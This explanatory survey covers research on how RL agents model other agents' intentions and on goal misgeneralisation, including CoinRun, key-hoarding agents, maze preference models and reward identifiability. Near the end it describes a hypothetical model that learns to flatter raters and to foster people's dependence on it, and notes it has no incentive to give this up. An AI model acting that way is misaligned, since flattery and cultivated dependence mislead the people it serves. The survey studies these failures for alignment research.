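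The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, and a child has to say where the owner will think it is. In Rabinowitz and colleagues' version, an agent saw its favourite object, walked away to reach a star, and could then go back. Sometimes the objects swapped places just as the agent reached the star. The agent could see only a five-by-five area around itself. It went back to its favourite object's old position if the swap happened outside that area, but not if it happened inside.

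The ToMnet observed the whole maze, including every swap, but still predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would go to the wrong place. It did so even when trained without swaps. However, it didn't learn exactly how far the agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

This test measures only how well the observer predicts where the agent will go, so an observer could pass it without representing the agent's beliefs as such. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of the observer to predict beliefs directly, but they needed the agents' reported beliefs as training data. These came from an extra output that did not influence the agents' actions.

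The ToMnet's predictions transferred to new agents of familiar kinds. One test used 120 newly trained agents, some of them blind, some with sight but no memory, and some with both. The ToMnet inferred an agent's kind from its past behaviour, and among the agents without memory it distinguished those that followed walls on the left from those that followed them on the right. It predicted unfamiliar kinds less well. In an experiment with agents that moved at random, a ToMnet trained on very predictable agents was worse at predicting erratic ones than a ToMnet trained on erratic agents, and vice versa. Training a ToMnet on both kinds removed this disadvantage.

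Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, tried to predict what people would do, using 75 recordings of players searching a damaged building for victims in Minecraft. Their system has separate models of the player's beliefs, desires and actions, but only the desire model is learned. Hand-written rules update the belief, which is a map of where the player thinks things are, and a standard route-finding algorithm predicts the actions. The desire model is a neural network that takes the map and outputs the place the player is heading for, which is closer to an intention than a desire.

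Nobody had recorded where the players meant to go, so the researchers had to infer it. They used the route-finding algorithm to generate routes to many possible destinations, and trained a second network to infer the likely destination from a belief and an action. They then trained the desire model on that network's predictions.

The researchers tested the system only on predicting which room or victim a player would go to next. It was right 73.0 per cent of the time on recordings it hadn't trained on. Tying parts of the network's activity to ten named concepts, such as "critical victim in view", raised this to 84.0 per cent. Three of these concepts described what the experimenters had told each player, for example whether the player knew what a warning beep meant. Without those three, accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent, and with only the three concepts about what was in view, it fell to 41.2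 per cent. The belief map did not represent whether a player understood the beep, and the researchers never compared the map with what players actually believed.

### Do agents that cooperate track each other's intentions?

Unlike a ToMnet, which only watches other agents, an agent in a team has to act on its predictions. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward is highest when every landmark has an agent close to it and no agents collide, so each agent should go to a landmark that the others aren't going to. The agents can see the landmarks and one another, but they have no memory.

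The researchers trained linear probes to predict from one agent's activity which landmark another agent would end up covering. This test was uninformative for agents trained with the standard method, MADDPG. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the successful episodes, so a probe that always predicted landmark 3 would almost never be wrong. The researchers therefore probed agents trained with one change, which was to shuffle the order in which agents appeared in one another's observations at the start of every episode. This stopped an agent from relying on, say, the second agent on its list always going to the same place.

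*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), an extended version of the paper, reports that the probes were 55 to 80 per cent accurate when they read the network's first layer, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Accuracy generally rose during the episode. Probes that read the agent's raw observations did little better than guessing. The observations contain all the information in the first layer, so the network must have converted it into a form that a simple probe can use.

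It is less clear that the probes detected intentions. Without memory, these agents couldn't commit to a landmark, so strictly speaking they had no intentions to detect. The probes also did better than chance on the first step. The researchers think this may be because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark, so the network may only have encoded which landmark was closest to each agent.

The researchers tested how the agents coped with new partners by pairing one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, named after a television character who insists on his own seat. Each Sheldon agent always goes to its own fixed landmark, leaving one free for the trained agent. In the run described above, agent 3's team covered all the landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes when landmark 3 was free, 5 per cent when landmark 1 was free and 2 per cent when landmark 2 was free. With agent 3's usual partners,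 the figure was 48 per cent.

The researchers then compared four ways of training the agents, each averaged over five runs:

| Training | Success with usual partners | Success with Sheldon partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One network shared by all three agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Several versions of each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |

Agents trained with shuffling performed almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones. With Sheldon partners, they did statistically significantly better than agents trained the standard way ($p = 0.044$). Shuffling may have made the agents worse with their usual partners, but five runs are too few to be confident of that ($p = 0.087$). Training several versions of each agent was meant to expose the agents to more varied partners, but it didn't help with Sheldon partners because the agents still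 developed favourite landmarks.

Even with shuffling, teams failed in about 60 per cent of episodes with partners that reliably did their part. Some of these failures probably came from poor navigation rather than from misjudging where the partners were going.

### Choosing a strategy to suit a new partner

In the cooking game Overcooked, two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Developers often train an agent with a varied pool of partners to prepare it for unfamiliar ones. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such an agent tends to settle on one all-purpose way of playing instead of adapting to each partner.

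A guessing game illustrates how hard it can be to adapt to a new partner. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob has to guess the number. Every pair that trains together invents its own code, so a Bob who meets a new Alice has to work out her code as they play. A single Bob trained with several Alices had more trouble adapting as the number of Alices in training grew.

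Ni and colleagues instead group similar training partners together and train one specialist to play with each group. They measure similarity by how well partners play with one another's teammates. For example, if two pairs each score 200 on their own but average 100 when they swap teammates, their similarity is 0.5.

The agent chooses a specialist by estimating which group its new partner resembles. Each group has a network that predicts what the partner will do next, and a general network trained on all the groups does the same. Suppose the general network gives an 80 per cent chance that the partner is about to fetch an onion, while one group's network gives 75 per cent and another's gives 20 per cent. The agent adds up the differences between each group's predictions and the general network's over the episode so far, then plays the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

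This agent was tested with ten new partners in seven kitchens. It matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. Performance dropped without the grouping or without the selection step, so modelling the partner helped.

An "intention" here is the next thing the partner does with an object, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Labelling intentions this way assumes that partners never change their minds on the way or press the button by mistake. Average scores were similar, though slightly lower, when the networks predicted only basic moves, so the choice of label did not matter much. The new partners also came from the same learning algorithm as the training partners, with different random bonuses added to their rewards. The result therefore shows that the agent can work with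 new partners similar to those it trained with, as with the ToMnet, but does not show how it would do with people.

### Where the failure lies

When agent 3 drives to a landmark that its partner has already taken, it may have misjudged where the partner was going, or judged correctly and ignored the information. If researchers use a probe to find out, the probe may also fail in the new situation even though the agent still represents its partner accurately.

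Researchers could distinguish these cases by running the old probe while agent 3 plays with Sheldon partners. If the probe correctly predicts where the partners are going and agent 3 still heads for an occupied landmark, the agent isn't using what it has represented. If the old probe fails, they could train a new one on the same episodes. If the new probe worked, only the old probe would have failed to transfer. If it failed too, agent 3 would probably have lost track of its partners. Matiisen and colleagues report probe results only for agents playing with their usual partners, so their experiments can't distinguish these cases.

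A small independent experiment from 2026, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tested more directly whether an agent uses such information. Two agents start at the bottom of a small grid and have to reach separate goals through three corridors. Neither knows the other's goal, and they are penalised if they collide. At the start, a probe of one agent's memory predicted its partner's corridor no better than chance. By the fourth step, it was right 75.5 per cent of the time.

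The experimenter then added the probe's pattern for a particular corridor to the agent's memory, as if the agent had concluded that its partner was going there. This slightly changed the probability of the agent's next move, but not its overall route. Only the pattern for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random pattern, and its effect was only 1.35 times as large. By contrast, similar edits to a Sokoban agent's plan for its own moves usually redirected the agent.

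The experimenter attributes the failed edit to the probe having found a pattern that predicts the partner's corridor but isn't the one the policy uses. If so, the failure reflects a limitation of the probe, and the agent may still use information about its partner in some other form. The two agents also shared network weights, so what the probe detected may have been a by-product of this sharing rather than something the agent inferred by watching its partner. A partner may also be visibly heading into its corridor by the fourth step, in which case the probe could have been detecting its position.

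The landmark agents are most likely to fail in how they use information about their partners. Agent 3's usual partners almost always left landmark 3 free, so agent 3 could earn its reward while ignoring where they went. Shuffling made such fixed roles harder to learn, and the agents performed better with new partners. Ni and colleagues' agent avoids this failure because its predictions about its partner directly determine which specialist it plays. If it adapts badly, it more likely made a poor prediction or lacked a suitable specialist.

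Agent 3's trouble with new partners may also have little to do with theory of mind. The designers wanted it to cover whichever landmark was left over, but it behaved as if it had learned to want landmark 3.

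## What do trained agents pursue in situations they have not seen?

Agent 3 steered well enough to reach landmark 3 even when a partner was already there. If it had lost its skill, it would not have reached any landmark. Researchers distinguish pursuing a wrong goal from losing skill, partly because an agent that pursues a wrong goal skilfully can do more damage than one that is merely incompetent.

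*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent in a situation unlike its training acts capably but earns little reward, because it seems to be pursuing something else. The corridor robot that drove smoothly to the red ball failed in this way. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. A robot that spins on the spot at an unfamiliar doorway has failed in this second way.

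Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly designed reward. The doorway bonus rewarded the robot for something nobody wanted, but a robot that goes to the ball gets no reward for it, and its reward function may contain no mistake.

Whether an agent "seems to be pursuing something" can be a matter of opinion, so Langosco and colleagues propose a test. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\xi$. Either the agent has some goal $R$ and mostly takes good steps towards it, or it is a mere device, following a fixed rule $d$ that links what is in front of it to a movement. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the test averages over them, with $\eta$ giving the weight of each:

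$$p_{\text{agt}}(\xi) = \sum_R p(\xi \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\xi) = \sum_d p(\xi \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

If reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two on average, the goal has misgeneralised. The researchers tried this test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that a path came from an agent with a goal when the path led straight to the goal's old location, and 7 per cent when it wandered at random until it reached a familiar route. The calculation is too slow for most games, so researchers have to watch what the agent does and guess what goal would explain it.

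### The coin and the keys

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same result. The agent was able to learn about coins, since the failure became much rarer when 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

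The CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic, either of which might hold its desires, and the researchers checked what each had learned. Over 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value the wall, the actor had learned to go right, and neither had learned to pursue the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's desires from its critic would therefore have predicted its behaviour incorrectly.

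In a second game, the substitute matched the reward less closely. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth picking up every key. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

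*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds this game and explains why training does so little to discourage key collecting. An agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up a little earlier than it should when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but still opens chests, whereas it makes long detours for keys when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

These experiments showed that trained agents can keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. In each case, however, the researchers identified that goal only after seeing the agent's behaviour. They could not have predicted whether an agent would learn "go right" or "go to the wall".

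### Testing what 298 agents prefer

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training. Their agents saw a picture of an eight-by-eight maze containing a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the attempt, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The maze changed with each attempt, but the object stayed the same for 3 million steps. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

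The researchers trained one agent on each goal. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which was always red or black. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. The researchers mainly used these agents for the first part of the analysis. For the second part, they trained another 190 agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

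To find out what an agent wanted, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Adding a new colour, green, and two new shapes gave 24 test objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

Training did nothing to make these choices consistent. An agent could have preferred red rings to blue crosses, blue crosses to green diamonds, and green diamonds to red rings, and still have had a perfect record in training. To test for this, the researchers gave each object a single score, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability of choosing A is

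$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A circular preference like the one above can't fit this formula, because no object can have a higher score than itself. The researchers fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all the agents, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73 per cent of the time, excluding near-ties, where the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. So the agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects were largely coherent, which is some reason to call them desires rather than scattered reactions.

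### What the agents came to want

The agents' preferences depended on more than the last object they had trained on. On average, shape influenced them more than colour. Crosses attracted them most of all the shapes and colours, and black attracted them least, probably because the maze walls were also black. Individual agents differed, however. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

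Agents also kept desires from earlier training. Brown and Young trained one agent on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It learned to want crosses, but unlike an agent trained only on the red cross, it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Agents trained in two stages generally showed the same pattern. Without distractors, the old goal never appeared in the second stage, so that stage did little to remove the agent's desire for it.

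When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it hardly developed one for the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up caring a lot about red and much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The maze agent could already find its new goal by going to the red object, so it had little left to learn about the shape. The training records fit this explanation, because agents often did worse for a while when their goal changed, but some whose new goal had a familiar feature did not.

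Blocking makes the order of training matter. When the two goals shared a feature, agents often cared much less about crosses if the cross came second in training than if it came first. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

Most agents left most objects alone, and reaching a typical object scored lower than reaching none. But agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more objects.

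### A model of how training changes desires

Brown and Young's predictive model, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape. A list $\phi$ records which features an object has. The agent's value for the object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where $S$ is a table of saliences that determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature. If the object is the only one in the maze, the agent goes for it with probability

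$$p = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}$$

The model then simulates training by adjusting $w$ at each step to increase $p + \tau h(p)$. Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to go for the object or not. The entropy term stops the object's value from rising forever, because the slope with respect to $p$ is $1 - \tau v$, which reaches zero when $v = 1/\tau$. In the fitted model, $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a target value of about 1.43 and a probability of about 81 per cent.

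If each stage runs until the value reaches its target, we can skip the simulation and calculate the new weights directly:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\; S^\top \phi$$

The numerator is the shortfall, which is the target value minus the goal's current value to the agent. The rest of the formula divides this shortfall among the goal's features.

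Take just three features, in the order (red, cross, diamond), and assume they are equally salient, so that $S$ drops out. The weights start at zero and the target value is 2. A red cross is $(1,1,0)$. It is worth 0 to the untrained agent, so the shortfall is 2, and dividing it between two features gives

$$w = (0,0,0) + \tfrac{2-0}{2}\,(1,1,0) = (1,1,0)$$

Now we train the same agent on a red diamond, $(1,0,1)$. The agent already values red at 1, so the shortfall is only 1, and each feature of the new goal gets half of it:

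$$w = (1,1,0) + \tfrac{2-1}{2}\,(1,0,1) = (1.5,\,1,\,0.5)$$

All three effects appear in this result. The weight on the cross is still 1, because nothing in the second stage touched it. Red has risen from 1 to 1.5. Diamond has reached 0.5, half of the 1 it would have had if the agent had trained on the red diamond alone. Adding up the weights gives the value of each object:

| Object | After red cross | After red cross, then red diamond | After red diamond alone |
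|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross in a new colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond in a new colour | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent has just finished training on red diamonds, which have reached their target value, but it values a red cross even more. If it goes for one of the two, it will choose the cross about 62 per cent of the time. Reversing the order of training would give weights of $(1.5, 0.5, 1)$ and the opposite preference. If the second goal had been a blue diamond, every feature would have ended up with a weight of 1 in either order, which fits the finding that order matters little when the goals share no features.

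Geometry helps explain why old desires survive. All the weights that give a red diamond a value of 2 lie on a flat surface, and training moves the agent's weights to that surface by the shortest route, which changes only what it has to. Brown and Young therefore describe training in several stages as a series of projections from one surface to the next.

In the full model, the features differ in salience, with fitted strengths of 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Leaving aside interactions between features, the shortfall divides in proportion to these strengths. A new agent trained on a red cross therefore puts about two thirds of the value on the cross, while one trained on a red diamond puts 56 per cent on red. The researchers saw this difference between their two agents. Because of the interactions, training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example,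 training on crosses makes rings slightly less attractive.

### How well the predictions worked

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions of it. The error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones and is 0 for perfect predictions. The last column leaves out near-ties.

| Version of the model | Average error | Preferred object predicted correctly |
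|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| No interactions between features | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.368 | – |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so an agent's history clearly matters. Across the whole set of agents, the order of the stages matters far less than one might expect from the red diamond example. Some of the model's success comes from predicting when an agent will go for neither object. When the agent did go for one, the model identified the preferred object 79.0 per cent of the time.

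The model could also predict the choices of kinds of agents it had not been fitted to. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that uses only the last stage. The full model can't be improved much without changing its assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Even when the researchers fitted those values directly to each agent's choices, which requires seeing the choices first, the error was 0.125.

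These results come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The preference for shapes probably reflects the type of network, since convolutional networks that classify images have a similar bias. The sum-of-features assumption suits objects that the researchers built by combining a colour with a shape, but it would not fit an agent that wanted matched pairs of fruit.

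### Colour, shape and luck

An earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggested the opposite about colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 attempts, apparently preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. Part of the cause was that shrinking the image to the size the agent received made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and built a simpler maze in which training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They then trained 100 agents in the same way except for the *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains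 on.

Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers offered a green line instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents receive an image as three separate grids, for red, green and blue light. Yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that relied on the green grid went for the green line, and those that relied on the red grid went for the gem. When the researchers removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them. The agents' apparent preferences for colours or shapes were largely the result of an arbitrary choice between two grids.

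There were also rare exceptions. Out of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it was as competent as the others. A developer who trained only a few agents would almost certainly not see such a case.

This matters for Brown and Young's results because they trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that their many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That argument is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but weaker for individual cases, such as the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds. Their red, green and blue each occupy a single grid, so the ambiguity of yellow doesn't arise, but other accidents of training might.

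### How a maze agent encodes its goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to control a mouse in a maze, with the cheese always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained with the cheese in the top right five-by-five area. They tested it in about 5,000 new mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

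The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. Three measures of distance predicted its choice between the cheese and the corner 82.4 per cent of the time, so the choice was not random. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for how far it had to walk, as if seeing cheese nearby set off the pursuit. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants the corner" are each true of this agent in only some mazes.

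The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in a layer halfway through the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activity laid out like the maze. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

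These channels, which Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal, track where the cheese is, so they fit the definition of a belief better than that of a desire. Editing them is like showing the mouse cheese that isn't there. The mouse's reaction supports this reading, since it tended to ignore the cheese when an edit placed it far from the top right-hand corner, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. Whatever determines how much the cheese matters to the mouse must be at least partly elsewhere in the network. The 11 channels also don't hold all of the network's information about the cheese's position, because moving the real cheese had more effect than any of the edits.

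*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a forum post on the same network, describes channels in a layer closer to the output that push the mouse in a particular direction. When a "go right" channel was strongly active at a fork in a training-like maze, going right led to the cheese 98 per cent of the time. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, going right led to the cheese 33 per cent of the time and to the corner 65 per cent. The mouse went right in nearly all cases. Its steering worked as before, but the signal it followed no longer reliably indicated the direction of the cheese.

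In a later test in the same post, switching off a similar "go up" channel in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent. This confirms that the channel affects what the mouse does, but it doesn't show that removing the channel repairs the mouse's goal. Going up is rarely useful in those mazes, so anything that discouraged it might have helped.

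In the game Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, each of which opens a lock, before it reaches a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, reports that in a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to the gem, it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Like the agent that hoarded keys, it kept pursuing keys when they were no longer useful.

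In this agent, the same channels responded to every target, at different strengths. Adding one fixed number to every activation in a layer switched the agent to the green key in up to 94 per cent of attempts, and it still steered well. The thesis proposes that this edit makes the network's state look like a later stage of the game, because activity in the network starts strongly negative and rises each time the agent collects a key. If that is right, the edit may have changed what the agent took to be already finished, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. Most of these results come from a single saved copy of one small network.

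### Orderly desires that nobody intended

In new situations, the desires of Brown and Young's maze agents are mostly consistent, and a model with ten weights per agent can predict many of them. For most of these agents, "generalises poorly" therefore can't mean that a desire becomes erratic outside training.

Many of the agents' choices were not mistakes. Someone who trains an agent only on red crosses hasn't specified whether it should prefer a red ring or a blue cross, so neither choice is wrong. Choosing the yellow gem was a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. CoinRun is different because the coin, which was the intended goal, was still there and the agent ran past it.

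The connection between the reward and the desire generalises poorly. The reward in these experiments was correct and the agents learned to collect it, but it did not determine what they would pursue in other situations. That depended on details a designer would hardly consider part of the goal, such as which grid of the image a network happened to use or what it had trained on before. Good scores in training don't reveal the problem. The agent in the worked example would have looked successful on red diamonds, and its developers would have had to offer it both objects to discover that it preferred red crosses.

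Predicting such desires helps to a limited extent. Brown and Young's model gets about one in eight clear preferences wrong, and they needed choices from hundreds of similar agents to fit it. They also knew in advance which ten features could matter. The developers of a larger system may have neither hundreds of similar agents nor a list of the features that could matter.

The same agents found their way through mazes they had never seen. This is weak evidence that their knowledge of mazes generalises better than their goals, because they had far more practice with new mazes than with new goals. In training, the maze changed at every attempt while the goal stayed the same for millions of steps.

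## Why would desire transfer less well than belief?

Brown and Young's agents had so little practice with new goals that their results can't show whether desires are inherently harder to transfer than beliefs. There are several arguments that desires would transfer less well even with equal practice, but some apply to beliefs too.

### Rewards that call for the same behaviour

In the corridor robot's training, every mug was red and nothing else was. "Reach the mug" and "reach red things" therefore earned the same reward on every attempt, and more training of the same kind would not have separated them.

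*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much about an agent's reward function remains uncertain even with unlimited data about its behaviour. The results also show which goals an agent could have while behaving perfectly in training.

The best-known case is *potential-based shaping*. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, with 0 for states that end the attempt, and change the reward to

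$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

What remains after the terms cancel depends only on where the agent started, so it can't favour one course of action over another. The doorway bonus with a matching penalty for leaving was an example, with $\Phi = 0.1$ in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. This kind of ambiguity does no harm in a new building, because the terms cancel whatever the layout.

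Other ambiguities are less benign. Skalse and colleagues prove that a second reward $R'$ has the same best policies as the first if and only if there is some function $\Psi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were already best. $\Psi$ is the value function that goes with the new reward. We can choose any values we like for the states, then set the rewards so that the best actions live up to those values and all others fall short. For example, if the mug is always on the left, a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 1 for every move other than "left" call for the same driving. They call for opposite driving once someone puts the mug on the right.

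Even knowing exactly how much the agent values each action isn't enough to predict how it will value them when the environment changes. Suppose a push opens a sticking door 70 per cent of the time. One reward gives 1 if the door opens and nothing if it stays shut. Another gives nothing if it opens and 2.33 if it stays shut. Both average 0.7 per push, so both make pushing better than an alternative worth 0.5. If someone then oils the door so that it always opens, pushing is worth 1 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any action whose consequences have changed, a reward that fitted the old environment perfectly can have any average in the new one.

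That theorem applies only when rewards depend on where an action leads, and it concerns an observer who sees only the agent's values or behaviour. The robot itself receives a reward of 1 when the door opens, so it can tell the two apart if it learns to predict its rewards. It still cannot determine what a blue mug is worth, because it has never encountered one.

Training can leave beliefs underdetermined too. If every locked door in training was both red and on the left, the robot can't tell which feature predicts that a door is locked. Underdetermination alone therefore doesn't explain why desires would transfer worse. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests one difference. An agent needs an accurate picture of the world to be competent at enough different goals, but competence at a single goal doesn't comparably constrain what that goal is.

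### Looking corrects a belief but not a desire

If the robot wrongly believes that the mug is in the left-hand room, it can drive there and see that it isn't. But if it wants red things when its designers meant it to want mugs, it drives to the red ball and gets what it wants, and nothing it sees there counts against the desire.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum post written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, makes this argument about more capable systems. Its example is a hypothetical model that has learned, from an accident in its training data, to start its answers to logarithm problems with a 2. This habit eventually causes errors, such as code that won't compile or a simulated bridge that behaves oddly in a storm. A capable model can trace the error to the habit and stop relying on it.

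Suppose the developers tried to teach the same model to be nice, but their raters also rewarded flattery. The model ends up wanting to seem nice and wanting people to depend on it. It may notice the second desire, but that desire doesn't cause errors in its calculations, so whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on its other desires. The post compares this to how people try to stay calm in a maths test because they want to pass, but don't give up condoms just because evolution favoured having children.

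The argument no longer holds if the agent keeps receiving reward and learning from it. A robot that values the ball but earns no reward there will lower its estimate of the ball's value a little at each visit. On de Font-Reaulx's account, in which reward is evidence about a hidden value, this would be evidence correcting a desire. But the correction requires reward to be lower when the agent pursues the wrong goal. If raters like flattery, for example, their ratings will not train an agent to stop flattering them.

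Beliefs also go uncorrected more often than the argument implies. The robot stores the mug's location in its memory, which it updates as it drives. But what it knows about sticking doors may be stored in the network's weights, which stop changing when learning ends. Even if the robot could still learn, it might never get the evidence it needs to correct a false belief. For example, if it believes red doors are locked, it has no reason to try one.

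A goal can also be held in memory. If a robot takes its recent rewards as an input, it can detect during an attempt that balls give no reward and switch to mugs without any change to its weights. The important division is therefore between what an agent can revise while it is in use and what it can't, which only partly matches the division between belief and desire. Most of the agents described so far can revise their beliefs about the current situation while in use, but not their goals.

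Some desires also depend on beliefs. A robot that goes to red things only because it believes they mark charging points will stop when it learns that they don't. Similarly, a model that wanted to have whatever values its developers intended could learn from evidence about those intentions. The Goodfire post accepts this, but points out that the developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the others.

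Better beliefs can even make a desire less definite. *Value generalisation theory of change* uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when an agent's picture of the world changes and goals expressed in the old terms are no longer well defined. A goal involving mugs is clear enough to a robot that divides objects into mugs and non-mugs. Once the robot has learned about measuring jugs, thermos cups and lamps shaped like mugs, it has to extend the goal to things that its old categories never separated, and it can't work out how to do that by learning more about those objects.

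### An image at every step, a reward at the end

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so an agent that learns to predict its next image gets that many corrections at every step. The reward is one number per step, and for the corridor robot it is 0 until the last step. An agent therefore gets much less feedback on anything it has to learn from reward alone.

*WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy on robots that follow written instructions. The usual critic learns only to predict the return from a single camera image. The researchers replaced it with one that takes in several past images and also predicts how the network will encode the next one. With a robot-control model called π0.5, success on familiar simulated tasks rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 per cent, but it rose from 49.3 to 64.4 per cent when the researchers changed things like the visual appearance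 or the instructions. Giving the critic the past images without also training it to predict the next encoding did not reliably help. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, improved only from 77.1 to 77.9 per cent in the changed conditions.

Varying the weight that training gave to prediction also shifted success far more in changed conditions (10.6 percentage points) than in familiar ones (2.7 points). This is good evidence that training on return alone is a poor way to teach an agent values that must also work in new conditions.

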